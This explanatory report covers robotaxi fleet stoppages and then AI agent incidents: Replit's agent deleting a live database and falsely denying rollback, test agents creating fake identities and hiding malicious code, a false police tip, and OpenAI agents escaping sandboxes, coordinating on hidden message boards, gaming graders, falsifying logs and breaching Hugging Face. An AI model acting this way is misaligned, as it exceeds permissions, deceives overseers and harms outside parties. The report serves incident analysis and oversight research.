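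By early August people could order Baidu's cars again in a few outlying districts of Wuhan. On 18 August the company updated its risk notice, which now lists network failures, communication breakdowns, hacking and power cuts as known risks that passengers accept by ordering a ride. A week later China's legislature began considering a draft law that would make manufacturers answer for traffic violations committed while a car was driving itself, unless they could prove that the system wasn't to blame.

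Pausing the growth of every fleet was reasonable because other companies might share the fault. The pause would have been more useful if the public had learned what the fault was. A Wuhan transport official promised in April that the authorities would publish their findings, but by early September Baidu still hadn't disclosed the cause or what it had fixed. Regulators may have told other companies the cause privately. After Knight Capital's trading disaster, by contrast, any broker could read how an old setting had reactivated abandoned code and check its own servers for the same mistake.

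Gioino (2026) points out in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* that the United States has no federal law on the safety of driverless vehicles. Waymo resumed service in most of San Francisco the day after the blackout. It later told California's regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that needed to be addressed in the regulator's current work on new rules.

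### The crash record in ordinary traffic

Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do. Waymo's (2026) newest figures cover more than 270 million driverless miles in five US urban areas up to the end of June 2026. Over that distance, the company reported 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had, regardless of who was at fault. That is 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 for Waymo's cars, compared with over 1,000 for human drivers. Waymo also reported 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death.

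The figure for serious crashes is based on very few events. Waymo's safety dashboard, which covers the period up to March 2026, shows a 94% reduction, or 47 fewer crashes (Waymo, 2026). That means Waymo had about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 50. Luck can affect numbers this small, but even if Waymo had been unusually lucky and would normally have had nine, the reduction would still be 82%.

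Waymo produced these comparisons itself, but it has to report crashes to federal authorities, and insurance evidence also supports its results. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and people have, cites work by Di Lillo and colleagues that found large reductions in liability claims compared with human drivers in the same postal areas. It also cites a study by Kusano and colleagues of 56.7 million Waymo miles, in which crashes between vehicles at intersections fell more than any other type. The caution that left cars stranded at intersections when traffic lights failed may well be part of why they are safe at intersections under normal conditions.

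This record covers only city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and the results don't carry over to Baidu's cars, which use different software on different streets. It also leaves out blocked ambulances, which don't count as crashes. Above all, a rate per mile is an average over mostly normal days, so we can learn little from it about a rare event that affects the whole fleet at once.

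Still, the benefits so far look far larger than the harm from the two stoppages. Even if the delay to the ambulance had terrible consequences, hundreds of avoided injury crashes would outweigh that harm. The balance could shift as fleets grow, because the number of crashes avoided should rise roughly in proportion to the number of cars, while the harm from a mass stoppage could rise faster. Drivers can get around a few stalled cars, but several times as many could block every route through a district, including those that recovery crews need.

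### Whether stopping is a safe default

Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state that a driverless car should reach when it can't continue its trip. For one car on a quiet street, stopping is usually a good choice because it keeps the car from hitting something while its software can't handle the situation, and it gives people time to help.

But a stop in a traffic lane may not deserve the name. Smith has argued for years that the industry's definition needs a minimum standard. If a car pauses in a live lane in a way that a human driver wouldn't, Smith would arguably classify it as level 3 automation instead of level 4. (Level 4 cars are supposed to reach safety without a person's help.) Zhu similarly said that the cars in Wuhan should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. That isn't always possible. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a study of how cars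 can get moving again after such a stop, accepts that a car should sometimes stay in its lane because moving would increase the risk.

Stopped cars also need people to deal with them. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reviews incidents in which driverless cars got stuck. In many of them, emergency workers had to contact the company or switch off the self-driving system by hand. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), a remote operator in Germany has to assess the situation after a car makes this kind of emergency stop. The rule is sensible for one car, but if 100 cars stop together, operators have to make 100 assessments when they are busiest or can't connect to the cars.

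Staff could clear some stuck cars faster by driving them remotely. Tesla's remote staff can already do this at up to 10 miles an hour, according to the Markey report. But each car would need a person's full attention and a good connection, so remote driving would be least useful in failures like those in San Francisco and Wuhan.

It would be better if each car could get out of the way without help. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars typically pull off the road if they lose timely contact with staff. The Markey report points out that this assumes the car can find a safe place by itself. A company could test this by cutting the connection to some cars, with safety drivers on board, and recording where they stop.

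The hardest case would be a major earthquake, which San Francisco has to expect. It could knock out the traffic lights and the mobile network at once, block streets with rubble and send ambulances all over the city. A few hours without power does most cities no lasting harm, but a fleet that blocked rescuers after an earthquake would make the disaster worse. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after the mistakes in the blackout, regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. This seems a fair condition for letting the fleets grow, and a company whose cars can clear the road unaided should have little trouble meeting it.

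## Software agents that went beyond their instructions

Software agents that can't work out how to proceed often look for another way to finish, even if that means ignoring an instruction or involving strangers, whereas a driverless taxi usually stops. In July 2025 an agent deleted a customer's database. A year later, one agent invented people to win over a programmer, and another sent the police a made-up murder tip. All three were malfunctions, since nobody wanted the harm.

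### The deleted database at Replit

Replit sells an AI agent that builds software from descriptions in ordinary language. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had been building a web app with it for nine days, according to an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software, and had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page. The agent deleted the app's live database anyway. The database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs.

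The agent also produced fake data and test results, and told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, wouldn't work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway (Fortune, 2025). The false claim about the rollback could have done more harm than the deletion, because a customer who believed it might have given up on recoverable data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" and offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist (2025). Replit then separated development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can plan changes but not make them, whereas the earlier code freeze had been only an instruction in a chat.

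The agent later wrote that it had "panicked". This tells us very little. A language model that someone asks to explain its behaviour will produce a plausible explanation, which may have nothing to do with the cause. (The same month, somebody hid an instruction to wipe users' files in Amazon Q, another coding tool, but that was a planted goal and not a malfunction.)

### The invented programmers in a British government test

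A stranger case occurred in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test of hacking ability in which agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents internet access to download tools. It also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, to measure the most the models could do.

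AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions in total against real people or organisations. One agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, took most of these actions. It tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer for approval. When someone publicly challenged the proposed change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

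It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. On GitHub, the site that hosted the project, it left notes offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. (OpenAI's agents also worked together when they broke into Hugging Face that month.)

The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI found that no harm had resulted, but judged that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided and that this had depended on human vigilance. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and shut down every run within an hour.

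AISI accepts some of the blame. An error in the prompt led some agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. AISI also hadn't told the agents not to deceive people, because it thought models trained to behave well wouldn't need to be told. But in some runs, agents went beyond the task even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI still doesn't know how far the main agent understood that the people it was writing to were real.

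### The false murder tip

Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its models, made up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. On 18 July 2026 the model reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia that had a form for sending tips to the police. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and submitted the tip without contact details. The page contained no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's account at length.

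Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, open accounts, buy anything, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but it hadn't forbidden submitting forms. The company thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. That is probably true, but a detective who read the tip would have had no way to know.

No detective read the tip, because the website marked it as spam. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police criticised the delay and said unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families". Anthropic shut down the process that had produced the tip and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring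 reliably catches such behaviour.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the false tip and several other kinds of overreach. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university's online tool it needed for a scientific analysis, so it found a flaw in the university's server and used it to run commands there. In another, Claude Mythos 5 was helping a researcher with a statistics project. It took an access token, a kind of digital key, from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying the fee. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that a model also submitted forms on another government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

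Anthropic classes most of these actions as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Anthropic considers their real-world impact minimal. The false tip doesn't fit the "persistence" category well, since nothing was blocking the model. Its task was open-ended, and sending a tip was one way to do it.

### What the three incidents have in common

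The agents in all three cases had broader permissions than they needed. Replit's agent could alter the live database while it was still developing the app. AISI's agents needed to download tools, but they could also open accounts and write to strangers. AISI could have prevented most of this with the finer network controls it already used in all its other evaluations. Anthropic's agent could submit forms on any page it reached.

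The agents could also do things that are hard to undo. Lemkin got the database back because a recoverable copy existed, but a copy can't undo a message that a stranger has already read, so it is best to catch mistakes in messages before the agent sends them.

No person had to approve the action at that point. The limits were mostly instructions in a prompt, which models usually but don't always follow. A database that blocks all deletions until a second person approves them will do so however the agent interprets its instructions. Agents also need an acceptable way to give up, because an agent that believes its task is impossible and can't report this and stop has a reason to try something worse.

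In 2026, worryingly little of the protection came from the people running the agents. Most of it came from a volunteer's caution and a police website's spam filter. Norbert Wiener's warning about off switches also applies, because AISI could stop its agents within an hour but took three days to learn that it needed to.

### How often agents overstep

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measure, studied agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. As part of this work, it collected incidents in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, and its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 so far. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone or concealed what it had done. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent disabled a monitor or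 erased the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

The 44 incidents show that agents sometimes go beyond their instructions, but not how often. METR took 18 of the incidents from its own tests, choosing the most interesting from a larger set that included over 100 cheating solutions. Another 24 came from public documents, and METR believes most of these happened during real use. Companies shared the last two anonymously. Anthropic's safety reports supplied 21 of the 24 public cases, probably more because Anthropic publishes a lot than because its models behave badly. METR can't rule out that companies missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

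An agent's rate of cheating in tests differs from its rate in ordinary use because testers choose situations in which cheating is possible and tempting, and most everyday tasks offer no such chance. If, to use invented numbers, one ordinary task in 1,000 offered the chance and a model cheated in 4% of those, it would cheat in about 40 of every million tasks. The true rate could be higher than such an estimate if the model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested, or if real users give agents vaguer instructions and wider access than testers do.

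AISI's results are even harder to generalize. Agents took at least one out-of-bounds action in 8% of all runs, and in nine of the 43 runs (about 21%) with Mythos 5. But AISI had switched off the filters, some of the prompts were faulty, and the runs weren't independent, because later agents picked up what an earlier one had left online.

The closest thing to data from ordinary use is a set of conversations that people posted on the social network X. Researchers found 698 credible cases of scheming or similar behaviour in more than 180,000 transcripts, according to OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*. That is about one case per 260 transcripts, but people are far more likely to post a conversation in which something went wrong. AI companies have better records. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic how many times in the past year its internally deployed models had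 acted outside their authorized container, and complained in September that its reply hadn't addressed the question.

### How a rare error becomes a daily one

Anthropic has searched its records for cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests, or one in 47,000. That search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as bad, so the four incidents amount to a rate of one in 120 million.

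If each task goes wrong with probability p, and agents carry out N tasks independently, then:

expected number of incidents = N × p

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^N

At a rate of one incident per 47,000 tasks, a company whose agents carry out a million tasks a day should expect about 21 incidents a day, and the chance of a day without any is less than one in a billion. At one per 120 million, it should expect about three a year.

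Neither rate would apply to a company's office agents. The first comes entirely from hacking tests, where breaking in is the assignment, and the second includes many transcripts in which the agent had no way to reach the internet. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500, mostly because the agents had different tasks and different access. A company may therefore gain more by limiting its agents' access than by making the model slightly more careful.

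The formula for the probability of at least one incident also assumes that failures are independent, but failures among copies of the same model often won't be. If a popular website changes its layout, every copy may misread the new page at once, much as the blackout delayed San Francisco's robotaxis at the same time.

### Whether these are ordinary software errors

Many people in the software industry see these incidents as a familiar problem, in which someone gave a program access it shouldn't have had and the program did damage. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blamed the four break-ins on a misconfiguration, not on "a model deciding to break out". Anthropic gave a similar explanation in July, saying it had told Claude that the test was a simulation without internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner,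 so Claude treated real systems as part of the exercise. On the day news of the British case spread, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies" with the safety filters off (Willison, 2026).

If this is right, the familiar remedies are to keep test databases separate from live ones, give each program only the access it needs and require approval for serious actions. Kok Tin Gan, who runs the security company NyxLab, told PBS that the problem is increasingly about what authority agents have and which of their actions need approval.

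These remedies are good, and together they would probably have prevented all three incidents, but the diagnosis is incomplete. When Anthropic investigated the break-ins further, it found two faults in the models themselves: "biased reasoning", a tendency to dismiss or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. The company was most concerned by Mythos 5, which went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed.

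Knight Capital's router also had too much access, but it could only repeat one wrong action very quickly. An agent with too much access can try many different actions, including some that nobody thought to forbid. Anthropic's list of five prohibitions didn't cover a police tip form, and a much longer list would still have missed some actions.

Permissions also control only what an agent can do with its own account. Mythos 5 had no authority to change the open-source project, so it tried to persuade someone who did. Cutting off its internet access would have stopped it, but much of the work people want from agents involves writing to other people.

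### What companies have to report

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An accompanying voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report, from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for harm to property. The Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants.

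California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include deaths and injuries caused by loss of control over a model or by its theft, and harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, even if nobody is hurt, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

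In October 2026, the White House ordered AI companies to report security incidents, according to Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026).

None of the three incidents in this section clearly meets the European or Californian definition. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was small or reversible. People learned about them because Lemkin posted screenshots and because AISI and Anthropic chose to publish. Rules that apply only after serious harm leave out near misses, which are more common and let people learn with less harm. Knight Capital's earlier mix-up with test data was a warning of this kind.

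A reporting deadline also doesn't help when the company hasn't noticed the incident. California's 15 days start at discovery, so even if the law had covered the false tip, Anthropic could have taken 72 days to find it and still met the deadline. The law would have to require companies to monitor their agents as well as report incidents.

Outside auditors could check that monitoring if they have access to the logs. METR has begun this kind of work. It has an initial eight-week agreement with Anthropic, which the two can extend, and AISI plans to have METR review AISI's own incident. An auditor with full access could also publish how many tasks the agents carried out for each one that went wrong, a figure missing from almost every account of these failures.

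## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face without being told to. About 700 agents took part, and most were trying to cheat on a test of hacking ability. The break-in was a malfunction, like the incidents at Replit and Anthropic, but this time the agents also led each other to do worse things.

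Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) alongside a longer technical report. METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

### From the first note to the break-in

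OpenAI meant these agents to work alone. Each had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and many had no internet access. But they all installed software from the same internal store, and an agent could leave files there for others to read.

On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in the store asking any agent that had the file to upload it. The next day other agents found notes like this and began writing their own. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the store, partly by using tips others had posted.

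OpenAI's staff saw parts of this at least three times before the break-in. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert led responders to agents using the store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents used the store so heavily that it crashed, and responders discovered that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders of the response still didn't know how much the agents were communicating.

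OpenAI had trained its main research model during the weeks when the first message board existed, and rebuilding the store couldn't erase what the model had learned. On 8 July, agents running that model found a new way to leave each other messages. They also got back onto the internet. On 10 July, one of them found working login keys that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal confidential data, and by the afternoon another was running its own commands on the company's servers. Within the next 13 hours, agents had administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

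At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR couldn't find out why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day, in a statement that included a comment from Hugging Face's chief executive (OpenAI, 2026).

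METR and Redwood studied the period from 7 to 13 July in detail. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart sent each other over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran the research model, which OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never planned to release. The others ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, but with some of its safeguards switched off for the test.

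OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents that week, so most never used the message board. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined the attack. Coming across the other agents seems to have made an agent much more likely to take part.

### Why the attack gained the agents no score

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw that it must use to reach a hidden piece of text called a flag. Within hours of starting the main message board, agents worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into the programs. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks.

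The agents held back because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, which describes a second check, under which a flag counts only if the agent obtained it through the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test left this check out, but the agents didn't know that. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag, because they expected the grader to find the flag in that agent's records and fail it.

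The agents therefore spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist. Some tried to replace the programs they had to break into with easier ones. Others tried to interfere with the grader or falsify the records of their own actions. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it studied, though all of these entries were small and obvious tests.

The agents targeted Hugging Face to look for clues about the grader on its servers. METR looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 mentioned this kind of reason. It was the main reason for about 60, while about 30 were mostly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI model sorted the reasons and METR didn't check its work closely, so the exact numbers are uncertain. In July, OpenAI had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. METR's explanation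 fits better, since many of the agents already had their flags.

If the agents had known how easy OpenAI's grader was to fool, most of them would probably have had no reason to attack anyone. The danger would have been very hard to predict from the test's design because it came from the agents' false beliefs about the test.

### Four causes

OpenAI blames four patterns in the models' behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals.

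The reward hacking began in training. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, which made the model more likely to do similar things in future. OpenAI later found that such cheating had become more common during a training run that helped produce the main model.

Persistence mattered because many of the tasks were probably impossible. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If that figure counts each task once, agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700 tasks, and an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

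The agent that started the main message board had one of these tasks. After hours of work, it concluded that the flaw it was supposed to use couldn't reveal the flag. It then posted a request for ideas, where a person might have reported the problem and stopped. Within a few hours, more than 50 other agents were using the board.

The unauthorised communication probably came from training in teamwork. OpenAI teaches its models to divide up work through an official messaging tool, and it thinks they carried the habit over to situations where they didn't have the tool. In a made-up example that OpenAI considers typical, an agent leaves its answer to question 12 where others can read it and asks for the answer to question 19. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed about the same, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those sharing data, rose sharply.

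The clearest example of an agent adopting another's goal came during the attack. An agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems when it paused, reasoning that its instructions didn't cover this and that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent went ahead as if it now had permission, although the second had no more authority to approve the attack than it did.

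These causes are hard to remove because they resemble qualities that customers want. A useful agent keeps trying when a task is difficult, works well with others and acts on the messages it receives. OpenAI had deliberately trained the main model for persistence and teamwork, and it now has to teach its models when to stop and whose messages to ignore.

### How the agents divided the work and got in each other's way

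One agent did much of the organising. It had the same task as the agent that started the board but far more computing budget left, so the first agent passed on its notes. While the new organiser was active, it sent about 10% of the assignments on the board. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to the new organiser.

Other agents specialised in finding security flaws, searching for login keys or coordinating. They set up personal mailboxes and rules for pausing a shared job. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically so others could check who sent them.

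Some agents gave up their own chances of passing the test to help the group. Organisers looked for agents near the end of their runs and asked them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. One agent promised to take part, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another urged it to keep its word, arguing that it was already "poisoned" and had nothing to lose, while the result could help hundreds of others. The first agent then concluded in its reasoning that it should go ahead.

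The agents' writing is full of words such as "peers" and "altruistic", and the agents acted on appeals phrased this way. Those actions matter for safety whether or not the agents felt any loyalty. The wording doesn't show that they did, since a model that has learned from human writing and practised teamwork would probably use such words anyway.

The agents also got in each other's way. One complained that others were blocking its work on Hugging Face's servers and had ignored its requests to pause. Another announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and then carried it out. A third volunteered for an experiment that might crash its own system. The others never heard from it again, and some warned against repeating the test. METR believes the group achieved some things a single agent of similar ability couldn't have, but is unsure how much of the coordination helped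 and how much was a distraction.

A few agents refused to take part, including one that reasoned the attack was clearly unethical. Another agent asked on the message board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when a third agent vetoed it as manipulative. But METR found that ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. In all the transcripts, only three to six agents considered alerting a person, and none did. Some saw no easy way to do it, and one decided that reporting exposed login keys wasn't its task. Others posted their concerns on the message board, where most of the agents reading them were taking part in the attack.

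### The damage and who noticed it

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private collections of source code and some private data, and collected keys to the company's databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging system. They also used accounts on four other services and took over a program that a customer was running at Modal, a cloud computing company. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

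Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets. This was the most important limit on the damage, because many people and companies download models from Hugging Face, and a harmful change to a popular one could have spread to everyone who downloaded it. The agents had enough access to change one private code repository, but their proposed change never went into use. They apparently left the public models alone because changing them wouldn't have helped with the test.

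Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. It did so largely with its own AI tools and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The day after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether any of OpenAI's data had been affected.

OpenAI's investigation began when a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. The alert was about a different attack, in which agents had turned back to OpenAI's own research systems. Between the alert and 17:37, when responders began stopping the tests, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's servers. Some of these agents ran on a different unreleased model, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra,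 and they used keys and code that earlier agents had left behind.

OpenAI's staff had more time to respond than the 45 minutes Knight Capital had, but the agents were finding new ways in while people were still working out what the alert meant.

### The German wiki

During the same spring and summer, OpenAI's agents also used DseWiki, a dormant German wiki for programmers that anyone can edit, as a message board. Agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May, according to tbreak, a day before the first note appeared in OpenAI's internal store. They succeeded on 24 May. Over the next six weeks they posted about 18,000 messages under 3,700 names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). They traded answers to a test and shared ideas for getting around OpenAI's restrictions.

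Business Today (2026) reported that the wiki's moderator noticed the spam on 2 June and spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages one by one. On 19 June the agents worked out that the pages were disappearing in alphabetical order, and they began making backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ". In some posts, they discussed how to impersonate the site's moderators.

The activity stopped suddenly on 22 June, apart from a short burst in early July. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down. If so, somebody at the company knew, 19 days before its agents broke into Hugging Face, that they were coordinating on a public website. But the activity might have stopped because the test ended.

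The public found out about the wiki on 4 September because a group of outside researchers had looked for traces of unauthorised agents online. The group included Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale. OpenAI had kept quiet about the wiki for weeks, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). A spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki activity wasn't related to Hugging Face and wouldn't have belonged in a report on that incident.

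Volunteers soon found more sites, as Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described. Reuters reported at least ten, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008 and the personal websites of two Polish tech workers.

The wiki posts may have played no part in the break-in, as OpenAI says, but they are relevant to OpenAI's explanation of the incident. Its technical report calls the Hugging Face incident an "outlier scenario" that needed a rare combination of events. Unauthorised message boards were clearly not rare, even if the break-in was, and the agents couldn't have organised the attack without one.

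### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all use of the main research model by 25 July. It removed the shared software store from the research environment where the trouble began, and it is adding stronger barriers between its agents and the internet.

It also requires monitoring of the models' written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. After a severe alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The alert on 27 June was not a false alarm, so if staff had classed it as severe under this rule, they would have been expected to pause the test two weeks before the break-in.

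New training is supposed to address the causes more directly. It rewards agents for reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and it teaches them to distrust instructions from sources with no authority over them.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though the alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI also found that agents' tendency to break into systems can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software it uses for its public products. Both results come from tests after the incident, and OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitoring.

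The hundredfold figure may promise too much for agents that can share what they find. Take an invented example in which 700 agents each have a 1% chance of finding a way into a company. If they work separately, about seven will get in. If they share every discovery and all of them use it, one success lets in all 700, and the chance of that is:

1 − (1 − 0.01)^700 ≈ 99.9%

If each agent were a hundred times less likely to find a way in, its chance would be 0.01%. For agents that don't share what they find, the expected number of intruders would then fall a hundredfold, from seven to 0.07. For agents that do share, the chance that all 700 get in would fall only about fifteenfold, to about 7%. Better-behaved agents are still well worth having, but stopping them from passing on what they find is just as important.

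### The limits on the outside investigation

METR and Redwood had unusually good access. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and interviewed nine of the company's researchers. They accepted no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

But OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed to limit it to seven questions, six of which closely matched ones METR had already suggested for such investigations. The researchers couldn't examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate, or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, and it allowed them to quote only 30 passages of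 the agents' reasoning. METR says it disclosed in the report any removal that was important to the conclusions.

METR also disclosed that it depends on good relationships with AI companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It says these concerns influenced its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its findings.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, for much of the analysis. METR saw no sign that the model lied, but it made mistakes and often accepted the attacking agents' account of events. In one case it failed to make clear that a plainly malicious action was malicious. METR's evidence on deception is therefore weaker than its evidence on simpler matters, such as how many agents used the board.

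METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This would fill the biggest gap in the public record, since almost everything known so far about how training produced this behaviour comes from OpenAI.

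### A step toward takeover or a badly run test

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, thinks the incident went much of the way toward an AI takeover. In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described it as a major warning shot that might be the last.

The agents' abilities support this view. Hundreds of them worked together for days without human direction and gained control of servers at two companies. Some also stopped their own tasks and began collecting login keys and access that might be useful to the group later. This is especially worrying because both are useful for almost any goal, including taking power.

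The agents' aims were much less alarming. They were trying to pass a test, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to deceive people as well as the grader. They wrote out their plans in text that OpenAI could read. The attack also faded quickly once its coordinators stopped running. A takeover would need agents that kept going when people tried to shut them down. The closest example was on the German wiki, where agents discussed how to preserve their messages after a shutdown.

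Still, the agents' lack of a malicious motive is only somewhat reassuring, because a person could give similar agents a harmful goal. OpenAI expects attackers to use groups of such agents deliberately, and those attackers would choose more harmful goals than a test score.

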